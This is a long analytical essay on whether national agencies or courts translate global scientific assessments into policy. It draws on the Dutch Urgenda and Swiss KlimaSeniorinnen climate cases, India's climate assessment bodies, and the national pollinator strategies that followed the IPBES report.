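Dutch judges went much further than the American judges in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, who left the agency to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. In June 2015 the District Court in The Hague ordered the government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, a figure that came from the IPCC's 2007 report. The government lost two appeals, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made the order final on 20 December 2019.

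In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland. It also cited the IPCC, but did not set a percentage for emissions cuts. In both the Dutch and Swiss cases, a court brought the findings to government, a role a domestic agency could otherwise fill. But both countries had public bodies that worked on climate, so the cases offer limited evidence about countries without one.

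### From the IPCC's range to a Dutch order

The Urgenda foundation sued the Dutch government on behalf of the country's residents. It asked for a 40% cut in emissions, or at least 25%. The government was working towards the European Union's collective target of 20%.

According to the IPCC's 2007 report, developed countries as a group would have to emit 25–40% less in 2020 than in 1990 to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to 450 parts per million in 2100. That concentration would give a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The IPCC had set no target for the Netherlands, so the courts needed law to turn this conditional statement about a group into an obligation on one state.

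The District Court used Dutch negligence law. It held that the state owed residents a duty of care, but that Urgenda could not rely directly on the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2018 the Court of Appeal confirmed the order on the basis of the Convention instead. The Supreme Court approved that reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Article 2 of the Convention protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life. A state that knows of a real and immediate risk to people's lives or welfare must take suitable measures. "Immediate" means that the risk threatens people directly, even if the harm is decades away.
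2. Climate change is such a risk. The government accepted the science, so the judges did not have to settle any dispute about it.
3. Each state must do its part, even though emissions come from everywhere. The Supreme Court drew this from the UN climate convention and from the principle that countries must not harm one another.
4. To work out how large that part is, judges can use scientific findings and widely accepted international standards. Nearly every annual UN climate conference since 2007 had referred to the 25–40% range.
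5. The range applies to the Netherlands individually. The government had not explained why a country with one of the highest incomes per person in the group should do less than the group as a whole.
6. The government has discretion over climate policy, so the courts ordered only the bottom of the range.

The 25–40% range came from the IPCC, but the fourth step would have been much weaker if governments had not repeatedly cited it at their own conferences. The Dutch government had also endorsed the range at home. Its target until 2011 was a 30% cut, and in October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that rich countries' offers fell short of the 25–40% needed for a credible path to 2°C. The government then lowered the target without giving a scientific reason. The case would have been harder to win against a government that had never accepted the range.

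The judges also had to choose between two IPCC reports. The government argued that the fifth assessment, of 2013–14, had superseded the earlier report's range of emission cuts for 2020, since it gave no percentages for that year. The Court of Appeal thought the IPCC had simply moved on to targets for 2030. It also noted that most of the newer scenarios relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and doubted that the technology would be available on that scale. The court's reading seems fair, but governments usually ask specialists to make this sort of technical judgement.

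### What the order changed

When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2018, forecasters expected Dutch emissions in 2020 to be 23% below 1990 levels (range 19–27%). The order required a cut only two percentage points larger than the central forecast, or a little over four million tonnes a year. The forecast had improved largely because statisticians had revised the 1990 figure upwards, which made the same emissions count as a bigger cut.

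The government closed the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, about five years early. In April 2020 it announced a wider package, including subsidies for saving energy and plans to restrict the remaining coal plants. The restriction capped the plants at 35% of their capacity, but it took effect only in 2022, after the deadline. The government lifted it that June, when Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe.

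Dutch emissions were about 18% below 1990 levels in 2019 and about 25% below in 2020. The first official estimate for 2020 was 24.5%, just short of the 25% the court had ordered, but later revisions put the cut slightly above 25%. The pandemic caused much of the roughly 8% fall in 2020 by reducing traffic and energy demand, though the collapse in international flights did not count towards the national total. Cheap gas and a mild winter also helped. Emissions rose by about 2% in 2021.

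The Netherlands probably would not have met the order on time without the pandemic, but the order did change policy. The government had resisted it in three courts, so it is unlikely that it would have adopted the same measures anyway, and it cited the case when it announced the early closure of Hemweg. It is easier to say what the government would otherwise have done here than in any other climate case, because its lawyers spent years defending that policy in public.

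### The Dutch agency and the case

The Netherlands had a matching agency throughout. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, is a permanent public body that analyses environmental policy for the government and forecasts national emissions. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026) lists the Netherlands among the countries that leave progress reporting to an advisory body. PBL's predecessor hosted the office that supported the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions while it wrote the 2007 report, so the Dutch government was probably better placed than most to understand the range.

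Dutch policy at first followed the IPCC range, with a 30% target, but the domestic agency could not stop a later cabinet from abandoning that target. The case is further evidence that a matching agency is not enough to keep policy in line with an assessment. Because the Netherlands had such an agency, the case can't show whether one is necessary.

PBL also made it easier for Urgenda to win. It helped to produce the national energy outlook behind the 23% forecast, and the Court of Appeal used this public estimate to find a real chance that the country would miss 25%. In a country where nobody publishes such forecasts, a claimant would have to produce them and defend them against the government's experts. A court may therefore be a weaker substitute for an agency than the Dutch result suggests.

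### Whether the judges exceeded their role

The Dutch government argued that emissions decisions involve political choices that belong to ministers and parliament, and that the order amounted to an instruction to pass legislation, which Dutch courts may not give. IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules* contrasts the judgment with several American climate cases, in which judges declined to decide what they regarded as political questions.

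The Supreme Court agreed that climate policy is for the government and parliament to decide. But the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the European Convention, which includes protecting people against the government. The order also left the state free to choose its measures, including whether to pass new laws.

This answers the objection about measures better than the objection about the number, because how quickly a country cuts its emissions is itself a political choice about who pays and when. The court's stronger point is that the government had not justified its choice. The government planned to cut slowly until 2020 and faster afterwards, but it did not show that this would be feasible and effective enough, as the judges said it had to. In effect the court imposed a duty to respond, requiring the government to give reasons for departing from the science it had accepted. The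 government might have won if it had made a detailed case for 20%.

The government also said that its extra cuts would have no measurable effect on global temperature, much as EPA said of American vehicle standards in 2026. The Dutch Supreme Court replied that "no reduction is negligible", because every tonne avoided leaves more room in the global carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit and stay within a given temperature limit.

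### The Strasbourg judgment against Switzerland

The KlimaSeniorinnen ("climate seniors"), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that inadequate climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. After Swiss authorities and courts turned them away, they went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 by doing too little about climate change, and Article 6, the right to a fair hearing, because its courts had not properly considered the association's complaint.

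The Court relied on IPCC reports for the facts: that human emissions are warming the climate, that heat is especially dangerous for older people, and that governments can still limit the damage if they act quickly. It explained that it gave the reports particular weight because of their rigorous method and review. But it did not take a national percentage from them, as the Dutch courts had. It set out what a state's climate policy must contain:

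- a date for carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions;
- interim targets and a path for meeting them;
- evidence that the country is meeting those targets;
- regular updates based on the best available evidence;
- timely and consistent action.

Switzerland had not quantified how much it could still emit, and it had missed its own target of a 20% cut by 2020. The Court gave states wide discretion in choosing measures but less over whether to set adequate targets. Sixteen of the seventeen judges agreed Switzerland had violated Article 8. The dissenter, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone beyond what the Convention allows and that the ruling might do more harm than good.

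This demand is easier to satisfy formally than the Dutch order, because a government can publish a calculation without cutting emissions. It also left the choice of measures open. The judges thought that Switzerland, with help from the Committee of Ministers, was "better placed" to make that choice, according to the judgment as quoted in *Watch This Space Take 2* on EJIL: Talk!. The Committee, made up of representatives of the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises how states carry out the Court's judgments.

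### Switzerland's response

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough and accused the Court of judicial activism. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, said in August that Switzerland met the ruling's climate requirements. By March 2025 it had asked the Committee to close the case, according to Swissinfo.

In its decision of 17 September 2025, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (Council of Europe, 2025), the Committee of Ministers kept the case open but "strongly welcomed" the federal laws adopted after the judgment. It noted that Switzerland had now quantified its future emissions by a method of its own choice, and it ended its examination of adaptation measures, which the Court had not faulted. It also invited the government to consider setting up an independent national body to monitor climate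 policy and make recommendations.

The judgment contributed less to the laws than that wording implies. Swiss voters approved the 2050 net-zero target in June 2023, and parliament passed the revised CO2 Act in March 2024, a few weeks before the ruling. Both took effect in January 2025. The ruling more plausibly led to the quantified estimate of emissions, and perhaps to some of the detailed regulations. Under the narrow definition of influence, that is a small change in policy.

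Switzerland considered the proposed climate council, but the Federal Council told the Committee on 30 September 2026 that it would not create one, according to the legal scholars Boillet and Blattner (2026) in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*. They see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. In August, the environment minister, Albert Rösti, had said that the country would struggle to meet its 2030 target of cutting emissions by at least half from 1990 levels (Bulleri 2026, *Rösti*).

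In its latest decision, published on 4 December 2026, the Committee warned that Switzerland might miss the 2030 target and asked how the government intended to meet it. It welcomed an outside expert report the government had commissioned on its climate policy, according to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. The authorities plan to strengthen existing instruments instead of creating a separate body, and the Committee asked them to specify the steps. The Committee will return to the case by December 2027, according to Blick's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026).

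### Why the supervisors recommended an agency

Switzerland also had a matching agency. The Federal Office for the Environment meets the definition because it prepares climate law and carries much of it out. In 1996 the government also set up OcCC, an expert group to advise it on climate change. Greenpeace Switzerland, which supported the claimants, calls an independent expert panel a new concept for the country. That is fair if it means a permanent watchdog with legal powers, but not expert advice in general.

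The Committee's proposal therefore concerned the lack of an independent body to check whether the government's policy was working. The judgment makes this a continuing task, because Switzerland will have to update its targets and show that it is meeting them for decades. A court rules on the evidence before it and does not keep monitoring afterwards. The Committee reviews judgments from 46 countries at quarterly meetings of diplomats and had looked at the Swiss case only three times by December 2026, so it cannot realistically audit a country's transport and heating policies.

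The governments on the Committee may also have recommended a monitoring body partly because it was the least they could ask for. Each could face a similar ruling, so they had an interest in the softer option. The KlimaSeniorinnen (2025) say that the Committee stopped insisting on a national carbon budget and proposed the monitoring body instead. A budget that reflected a fair share of the global total could have forced Switzerland to make much deeper cuts, whereas a body that makes recommendations does not bind it to anything. The KlimaSeniorinnen supported the idea, provided that the body had a clear mandate.

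The outside arguments for the body came largely from the claimants' side. Greenpeace International commissioned Averchenkova's paper, which also considers how such a body might work in a decentralised country. This matters in Switzerland, where the 26 cantons control much of the policy on buildings. Australia, which is also decentralised, has a federal commission, and the state of New South Wales has its own.

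The Committee can do little about the refusal. It had only invited Switzerland to consider the body, so the government could decline without defying the decision. If the Committee concluded that Switzerland was refusing to carry out the judgment itself, it could refer the case back to the Court, but it has very rarely done so with any country.

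## Global climate assessments in India

In the mid-1990s India had the third-largest scientific community in the world, but only one official dealt with the IPCC. According to *Climate Change Science and Policy* (Kandlikar and Sagar 1997), a study of how Indian climate research reached policy, that official worked in the Ministry of Environment and Forests and also handled other issues from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. When the IPCC asked for authors or reviewers, the request sometimes never reached Indian specialists who could have helped, while others were asked to review several volumes at once.

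Scientists had no regular way to advise the government. Before UN meetings, officials consulted Delhi think tanks whose directors they knew, and one environment minister discussed specific issues with scientists in person. Kandlikar and Sagar knew of no comprehensive climate assessment written for the Indian government.

The ministry was in charge of climate policy, so it counts as a matching agency if the definition is read generously. But its one official mostly did the work of a focal point, so India before 2009 came close to having no matching agency.

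### Why the reports had little effect

Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, studied how international reports such as the IPCC's and the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a one-off 1995 United Nations report, influenced policymaking in India. He concluded that their effect was limited. Global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent research capacity on them, and few experts from developing countries had helped write the reports. He proposed including more of these experts, paying more attention to poor countries' circumstances and building up their research. He also preferred a continuing process like the IPCC's, which can adapt, to a single report.

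The government was partly responsible for the small number of Indian authors. According to *The predictive state* (Mahony 2014), Biermann reported in a 2001 version of the study that the government showed little interest in publicising the search for authors, paying for their travel or finding reviewers. Authorship and influence may therefore go together because both depend on how much a government already cares, as agencies and policies do.

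Indian climate research was also short of money. India's main climate research programme had about $2.5 million for five years, while its American counterpart had $1.7 billion a year. Kandlikar and Sagar describe an IPCC lead author who tried unsuccessfully for five years to get $10,000 for a computer that could run climate models. Foreign donors paid for most policy studies and preferred to fund work on how India could cut its emissions, so there was little research on what warming would do to India. The IPCC reviews published research, so extra Indian authors would have had little Indian work to contribute.

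The same ministry handled both biodiversity and climate change. Biodiversity provoked a fierce public debate in the early 1990s because proposed trade rules could have let foreign firms profit from Indian farmers' knowledge. Climate change came up during an economic crisis, and Kandlikar and Sagar had heard of only one parliamentary discussion of it. The difference can't be due to the ministry and probably reflects how obvious the economic stakes were.

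Indian officials used climate science when it answered a question they already had. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, a government laboratory in Pune, forecast the monsoon each year, and the government considered the forecast when drawing up the budget. This required both a public body to produce the forecast and a subject that finance officials cared about. Kandlikar and Sagar doubted that better links between science and policy would help much on climate change, because the implications differed so widely between and within countries.

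### The dispute over rice fields

Indian researchers also objected that global studies described their country inaccurately. The best-documented example is the estimate of methane from rice paddies, where microbes in waterlogged soil produce the gas as they break down plant matter without oxygen. In 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's paddies released 37.8 million tonnes of methane a year, more than a third of the world total from rice.

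The United States wanted the climate treaty to cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide, so a high methane figure would have increased India's apparent responsibility. The Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi campaign group, argued in 1991 that negotiators should count emissions per person. It also distinguished "survival" emissions, such as those from a poor family's stove, from "luxury" emissions, such as those from a large American car.

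With initial funding from the government, nearly fifty researchers from sixteen laboratories measured methane at seventeen sites. They estimated India's total at about 4 million tonnes, roughly a ninth of the American figure. Methane emissions vary with soil, weather and farming practice, and the studies had scaled up from fields to the whole country in different ways. Applying the IPCC's standard method later changed the Indian estimate only slightly. Kandlikar and Sagar complain that foreign researchers mostly ignored the result. Scientists now estimate that the world's rice fields emit around 30 million tonnes of methane a year, less than the American agency had attributed to India alone.

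The disputed figure came from an American regulator, not the IPCC, but the Panel faced similar disputes. Its second assessment, in 1995, drew protests because economists had put a lower monetary value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country. Such disputes help explain why many of the Indians Mahony interviewed in 2012 still saw the IPCC as a Western institution with little relevance to India. One ocean modeller told him that a reviewer had dismissed a research proposal by saying that "nobody reads the IPCC reports".

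### The 2008 action plan

India's policy began to change two years before the country had its own assessment body. In 2007 the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of industrialised countries. Mahony calls this essentially the first suggestion of a national cap. The government also set up an advisory council on climate change under the prime minister that year. In June 2008 it published a National Action Plan on Climate Change, which created eight "national missions" on subjects such as solar power, energy efficiency, water and farming.

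The IPCC's fourth assessment also came out in 2007, so it could have prompted the plan. But some commentators cited by Mahony thought India feared diplomatic isolation. In *Who Drives Change?*, Never (2012) looks for the cause of the change between 2007 and 2010 in small "communities of practice", whose members learned together and came to trust one another. Raghunandan (2020), in *India, Paris Agreement and Domestic Actions*, argues that India treated climate change mainly as a foreign policy issue and somewhat lost sight of the science. If that is right, the IPCC influenced India mostly by changing what other governments asked of it.

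The plan is therefore only a weak counterexample to the claim that an agency is necessary. The government acted before it had a national assessment body, but it did have a ministry and a new council, and it isn't clear how much the IPCC influenced the decision.

### The network and the glaciers

On 14 October 2009 the environment ministry held a workshop that led to the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment (INCCA). The network eventually linked 120 research institutions and more than 220 scientists, according to the news report *CLIMATE CHANGE-INDIA* (Global Issues, 2010). Most of the contributors worked for government institutes. The minister, Jairam Ramesh, was the network's main promoter, although many of the scientists had already worked together on India's first official report to the UN climate convention.

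A 2009 ministry document describes governments as "alarmed" by the IPCC's fourth assessment and working out the consequences for their economies. So INCCA was initially meant to follow up the IPCC's findings, which is roughly what a matching agency does.

In its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if they kept melting at the current rate. The date came from a 1990s magazine interview with a glaciologist and reached the IPCC through publications that had not been peer reviewed. The claim appeared in a chapter but not in the summary that governments approve.

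A journalist who investigated the claim told Mahony that Indian glaciologists had been privately questioning it for some time, but none wanted to contradict the IPCC on the record. Ramesh commissioned a review from a retired glaciologist, V. K. Raina, who found that some glaciers were retreating and others advancing, and that no trend could be attributed to human-caused climate change. The IPCC's Indian chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the review as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was wrong.

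The ministry was right about 2035, and a government without its own experts would have found the mistake much harder to challenge. But Raina's broader conclusion was much less sound, and the IPCC's mistake was not evidence for it. The case shows that a domestic body can both correct an international report and give weak national science an official platform.

The ministry founded the network weeks before the scandal broke, so the network can't have been a reaction to it. But its main assessment began afterwards, and Ramesh introduced it in different terms, writing in his foreword that India should not depend on "external studies" to learn about its glaciers, monsoons and sea levels. Early press coverage had already described INCCA as an "Indian IPCC". In 2011 Ramesh said that "climate science is politics" and urged Indian scientists to publish more so that Western scientists would not lead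 developing countries by the nose.

### The 2010 assessment

INCCA published a national greenhouse gas inventory in May 2010 and its main assessment that November, shortly before the UN climate conference in Cancún. People called the November report the "4x4 assessment" because it covered four sectors (water, farming, forests and health) in four regions (the Himalayas, the north-east, the Western Ghats and the coast).

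This assessment made projections for the 2030s, while regional studies usually looked to 2050 and beyond. Ramesh had insisted on the earlier period, and said in a speech that he had told the scientists to study a time when they would still be alive to answer for their results. The nearer dates made the assessment more relevant to ministers than the IPCC's longer-range projections. The choice of regions was less convincing, because it left out the northern plains, where much of India's wheat and rice grows. Mahony says limiting the study to four regions was at first a way to save time, and that the selection reflected natural resources and economic security more than the vulnerability of poor people.

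The assessment was also less independent than Ramesh's foreword suggests. The institute in Pune made the projections with PRECIS, a regional model that Britain's Met Office had built for developing countries. One of the authors, N. H. Ravindranath, had been a lead author of the IPCC's fourth assessment. INCCA used much the same methods as the IPCC, and some of the same people, to answer questions that the IPCC had not.

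The network's effect on policy is hard to find. In December 2009, seven weeks after the workshop and eleven months before the assessment, India pledged to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 20–25% between 2005 and 2020. Mahony traces no rule or budget to the assessment, but he did not try to measure the network's influence. He used press reports, documents and 27 interviews to study how climate science and national politics shaped each other.

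He does report one political effect. Opponents in parliament accused Ramesh of giving away India's "carbon space" by accepting international checks on its climate policies. Ramesh replied that Indian scientists had successfully challenged accepted findings, so the country had no reason to be defensive about monitoring. Contesting the IPCC may have made it easier for Ramesh to cooperate with other governments.

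### A second body and the 2020 assessment

Ramesh left the environment ministry in July 2011. India's next major assessment came from a different ministry, Earth Sciences, which had opened a Centre for Climate Change Research at the Pune institute in 2009. According to Ray in *Science and Culture*, the centre's work includes projections for both national assessments and the IPCC. Unlike INCCA, the centre is a permanent body with its own modellers. But its main job is research, and other ministries are responsible for turning the results into rules and programmes.

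The centre's *Assessment of Climate Change over the Indian Region* (June 2020) found that India had warmed by about 0.7°C between 1901 and 2018, mostly because of greenhouse gases, and that summer monsoon rainfall had fallen by about 6% between 1951 and 2015. It discussed how air pollution may have weakened the monsoon. It also reported that glaciers had retreated in recent decades across much of the Himalayan region, except in the Karakoram. Eleven years after Raina's review, a government body had broadly confirmed the IPCC's account and added national detail.

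In November 2021 India announced that it would reach net zero by 2070. The 2020 assessment is unlikely to have caused the announcement, because it dealt with the physical climate and did not propose an emissions target, and China and other large emitters had already set net-zero dates. The government continued to rely on outsiders. In an interview published by the Centre for Policy Research, a Delhi think tank, the climate policy scholar Navroz Dubash discusses how the think tank's team became the anchor institution for India's official long-term strategy on emissions.

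### Whether authors can replace an agency

If a country has no agency, some of its scientists can still help write the international report, where they can raise national questions and check national figures, and then explain the findings at home. But developing countries have been underrepresented. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that 42% of authors on several recent IPCC reports came from Europe and 19% from North America and the Caribbean. Less than a third came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, where more than three-quarters of the world's people live. The next assessment, however, will have a record share of scientists from developing countries among the more than 660 people from 90 countries writing its three main volumes, according to Eco-Business' *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*.

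India's experience suggests that authorship does not by itself win over a government. Pachauri chaired the IPCC from 2002, its most prominent position, yet his own environment minister publicly contested its work. Sponsoring the 1985 ozone assessment had not won over the British government either. Indian participation in the IPCC had risen between its first and second assessments, mostly in the volumes on impacts and economics. Some of the Indians involved told Kandlikar and Sagar that they had at least raised their concerns, but others felt that contributions from developing countries had little influence on the reports.

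Authorship seems to have done more for India's own institutions, because people who have written international reports know how to write a national one. Ravindranath worked on both the IPCC's report and INCCA's, and R. Krishnan, who led the 2020 assessment, was also a lead scientist on the IPCC's water cycle chapter.

We can't know from India's experience what would have happened if it had created a strong agency in 1990, and India is an unusual country. It could check a glacier date and a methane figure because it already had the laboratories and the specialists. A country with a handful of climate scientists could not do that, and might gain more from placing two of them on an IPCC chapter than from setting up a network. But Kandlikar and Sagar thought it more important that authors took part in an active debate at home. They described little such debate in India, where the ministry had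 one official assigned to the subject.

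## The IPBES report on pollinators and the national strategies that followed

Several offices each deal with a part of pollinator policy, whereas in India in the 1990s one official dealt with climate change alongside several other subjects. Bees, hoverflies and butterflies depend on how farmers manage their fields, which pesticides the state allows, how councils mow road verges and which land the state protects. Norway's 2021 action plan for wild pollinating insects involved six ministries, according to the European Environment Agency. The national focal point is the only office that IPBES can expect to find in every member country, and it usually has no power over a farm ministry.

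IPBES member governments approved their first report on a single subject, *Pollinators, Pollination and Food Production*, in February 2016. According to the report, animal pollination directly accounts for 5–8% of world crop production, worth $235–577 billion a year. It lists habitat loss, pesticides and climate change among the threats. *Pollinator Initiatives in EU Member States* (Underwood, Darwin and Gerritsen, 2017) stresses the IPBES report's finding that crops and wild plants need a wide variety of wild pollinators even where managed honeybees are plentiful. This is awkward for governments because the easiest way to be seen helping bees is to help beekeepers, who mostly keep a single domesticated species.

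### The coalition of the willing

In December 2016, at the UN biodiversity conference in Cancún, governments encouraged one another to use the report's recommendations. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs also invited other countries to go further. Eleven countries announced a "Coalition of the Willing on Pollinators", now called Promote Pollinators, on 4 December, and fourteen signed its declaration later that week, according to the coalition's *History*. Twelve of the fourteen were then EU members, and the others were Peru and Uruguay.

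The signatories promised to write and carry out national pollinator strategies, share experience and support research (Promote Pollinators, *Signing of the Declaration on the Coalition of the Willing on Pollinators*, 2016). Anne Larigauderie, the head of the IPBES secretariat, said the report had explicitly informed the coalition, and the founders say the same. This is therefore a fairly clear case of an international assessment leading governments to make a commitment.

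The commitment is light, though. A country joins by signing the declaration and naming a contact, and the secretariat, which the Dutch agriculture ministry has paid for, contacts each member at least once a year. The coalition had 31 member countries in June 2023, according to *Pollinators in the international policy agenda*, a talk by coalition staff member Thijssen (2023). Promote Pollinators' *Members* now lists 32, including Burundi, Ethiopia and Trinidad and Tobago. Thijssen said that governments were putting the science into practice, "though maybe not as much as you'd like".

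### Which strategies came first

Underwood and colleagues, working for the European Commission, recorded what nine of the founding members and Ireland had in place in October 2017, ten months after the signing.

| Country or region | Strategy by October 2017 | Government money |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | Action plan, 2013 | No direct funding |
| England | Strategy, 2014 | Small budget for local groups and projects |
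| Ireland and Northern Ireland | Joint plan, 2015 | Small budget, added later |
| Scotland | Strategy, 2017 | None allocated yet |
| France | Action plan, 2017 | Small budget, plus a research project |
| Belgium | Federal plan, 2017, mainly on honeybees | Research on wild bees |
| Netherlands | Expected in January 2018 | A group of national projects |
| Spain | In preparation | None listed |
| Slovenia | Targets due in a wider environment programme | Expected |
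| Denmark | None | Grants for creating habitat |
| Germany | None | Pollinator projects |
| Austria | None, only a target for more honeybee colonies | Beekeeping, research and farmland schemes |

The Welsh, English and Irish plans are older than the report, so it can't have caused them. British researchers had already reviewed the national evidence and listed what policymakers still needed to know. Britain had its own specialists and did not have to wait for an international report, as was also true of the United States when it made ozone policy in the 1970s.

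IPBES's influence is more plausible for the later plans. IPBES says that strategies in France, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea were "premised on the outcomes of the assessment". This is credible for the Netherlands, whose government launched the coalition, promised a strategy because of the report, and then wrote it. But a government can cite a report in a plan that it would have written anyway. Stout and Dicks (2022), in *From science to society*, trace political interest in pollinators to the 1990s. It grew after the sudden collapse of many North American honeybee colonies in the late 2000s and the argument over neonicotinoid insecticides in the early 2010s. A French or Belgian minister in 2017 therefore had reasons other than the report to publish a bee plan.

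Austria, Denmark and Germany were paying for habitat or research but had no pollinator strategy, while the strategies in Wales and Scotland had no budget. Ministries wrote most of the plans themselves, and few set up a body to carry them out. Britain had a permanent specialist office, the National Bee Unit, which has run a Healthy Bees Plan since 2009, but it was responsible for honeybees, and the main concern of the IPBES report was wild species.

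By 2022 these efforts had not reversed the decline of pollinators, although Stout and Dicks think it may have slowed in some countries. They blame limited funding, too few experts, a political preference for honeybees and a reluctance to change farming, among other things. Many plans also depend on volunteers. Any single strategy is hard to judge because in 2017 Britain was the only EU country with a systematic scheme for counting wild bees and hoverflies, and that scheme had only just started. There was too little data on more than half of Europe's bee species to tell whether they were at risk.

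### Ireland and Germany

Researchers and conservationists started the All-Ireland Pollinator Plan while Ireland was still recovering from its financial crisis. Jane Stout, one of the people behind the plan, said in The Irish Times' *Ireland joins international group trying to protect bees* that "conserving insects was far from most people's priorities". The National Biodiversity Data Centre, which manages the country's wildlife records, employs a project officer to help carry out the plan. Two public bodies, the Heritage Council and the state food board, Bord Bia, share the cost.

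This is close to the smallest possible implementing unit. It has no power over farmers or pesticides, but it turns research into separate instructions for councils, schools, transport authorities, farms, businesses and gardeners, on the theory that many small changes add up. According to the European Environment Agency, every council on the island has agreed to make public land friendlier to pollinators, and farmers can use a scoring system to see which simple changes would help most without cutting output. A monitoring scheme tracks the insects. The agency says that pollinators respond quickly where people create habitat, but that Ireland's pollinators as a whole remain in a precarious position.

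Ireland did all this without having promised a strategy. It was not a founding member of the coalition and joined only after its plan was running. Stout welcomed membership as a significant advance, and the IPBES report may have helped the plan win later government funding, but neither membership nor the report can explain why the plan exists.

Germany signed the declaration in Cancún. Its federal environment ministry and nature conservation agency gave it a matching agency for biodiversity, but it had no body or programme dedicated to pollinators. Ten months later it still had no national plan, although environmental groups had drafted one for the government to adopt. The federal government was paying for separate projects, and a foundation was paying for work in cities.

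In October 2017, researchers reported that the weight of flying insects caught at German nature reserves had fallen by more than 75% since 1989. The federal cabinet adopted an action programme for insect protection in September 2019. The insect study is at least as likely as the IPBES report to have led to the programme, since it was newer and German, and measured a loss the public could picture. The British Antarctic Survey's ozone measurements had a similar advantage over models of ozone depletion.

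Germany had far more official capacity than Ireland and had made a public promise, but it acted later. A small programme's clear focus seems to have mattered more than a ministry's size and wider remit. Alternatively, Ireland may have moved first because its plan required little of anyone, whereas a strong German plan would have had to restrict farming. A comparison of two countries isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

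### The European Union as a substitute

EU institutions now do most of the work of turning scientific findings into rules for member states. The European Commission launched an EU Pollinators Initiative in 2018 and revised it in 2023. The Nature Restoration Regulation, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to reverse the decline of pollinators by 2030. The European Environment Agency still takes its list of the main causes of decline from the 2016 IPBES report.

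The Commission also had the staff and money for the slow technical work that the coalition's members had mostly not done. In 2019 it asked experts to design a standard way of counting pollinators. They published a proposal in 2020, a project tested it in the field from 2021 to 2023, and in November 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced a regulation that sets out the method. Countries must have the scheme running by December 2026.

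Even so, national plans have come slowly. Apimondia (2026), the international federation of beekeepers' associations, reported in April that most EU countries still lacked a comprehensive one. Spain, a founder of the coalition, adopted its strategy only in September 2020, and Portugal approved its plan in March 2026, ten years after the IPBES report. The European Environment Agency says that "many countries" in Europe have national strategies, which is consistent with Apimondia's report if many of those strategies are not comprehensive.

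### What TRACK records

IPBES lists the effects of its reports in its Impact Tracking Database (TRACK), which held 617 entries in October 2025, according to Stott and colleagues. IPBES's *Impact Tracking Page* describes the database as an indicative list, mainly for communications, outreach and public relations. IPBES did not build it to provide evidence about countries without a matching agency. Most examples come from outside supporters and the press, and the secretariat screens them for basic eligibility but doesn't independently verify them.

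Many entries are not policies. One is a protest in Paris with fake blood, and another is a garden in South Carolina that cited the pollination report when it brought in bee colonies. If those were honeybees, they may have harmed wild bees, since several studies cited by Underwood and colleagues found fewer wild bees where beekeepers had placed hives.

The labels also don't clearly separate the steps of uptake. TRACK lists a British politician's speech calling for a ban on hunting trophies under "new/changed law/regulation", along with a bill that members of the US Congress had only introduced. Both are debate on the four-step scale. TRACK also counts donors' grants to help poorer countries use IPBES reports as impacts, under "new/changed investment".

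Some entries look solid. IPBES lists a 2017 Brazilian procedure for assessing the risk that pesticides pose to pollinators as "partly based" on the pollination report. Brazil's environmental regulator, IBAMA, issued the procedure and had been reviewing the danger of several insecticides to bees since 2012. One would most expect a report to be useful in a case like this, where a regulator was already working on the question when the report arrived.

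But TRACK cannot show whether agencies matter, however many good entries it has, because it contains only reported uses. It does not record the countries where nothing happened, so it cannot give a rate of use for any group of countries. IPBES's newer performance indicators would not solve this problem, since Stott and colleagues found that nearly 80% of them count activities and outputs, such as workshops and publications.

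### The Welsh motorway

One of the most striking entries concerns a planned section of the M4 motorway south of Newport, in Wales. According to IPBES's *In light of Global Assessment, Welsh Government Cancels Plans*, the Welsh Government dropped the £1.6 billion road "citing the findings" of the Global Assessment, IPBES's 2019 report on the state of nature worldwide. If that were right, an international report would have stopped one of Wales's largest construction projects within a month of publication.

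The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the reasons in a decision letter on 4 June 2019 (Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*). There were two:

1. On 29 April the Cabinet had decided that the government could not afford the road given its other priorities, and would not fund it. Without money there was no prospect of building it, so Drakeford could not justify taking people's land.
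2. Even with the money, Drakeford would have refused, because of the damage to the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage ditches with protected wildlife sites.

Drakeford's letter does not mention IPBES or the Global Assessment. The report also could not have caused the first reason, because the Cabinet met on the day IPBES delegates opened the Paris session at which they would approve the report, and IPBES published it the following week.

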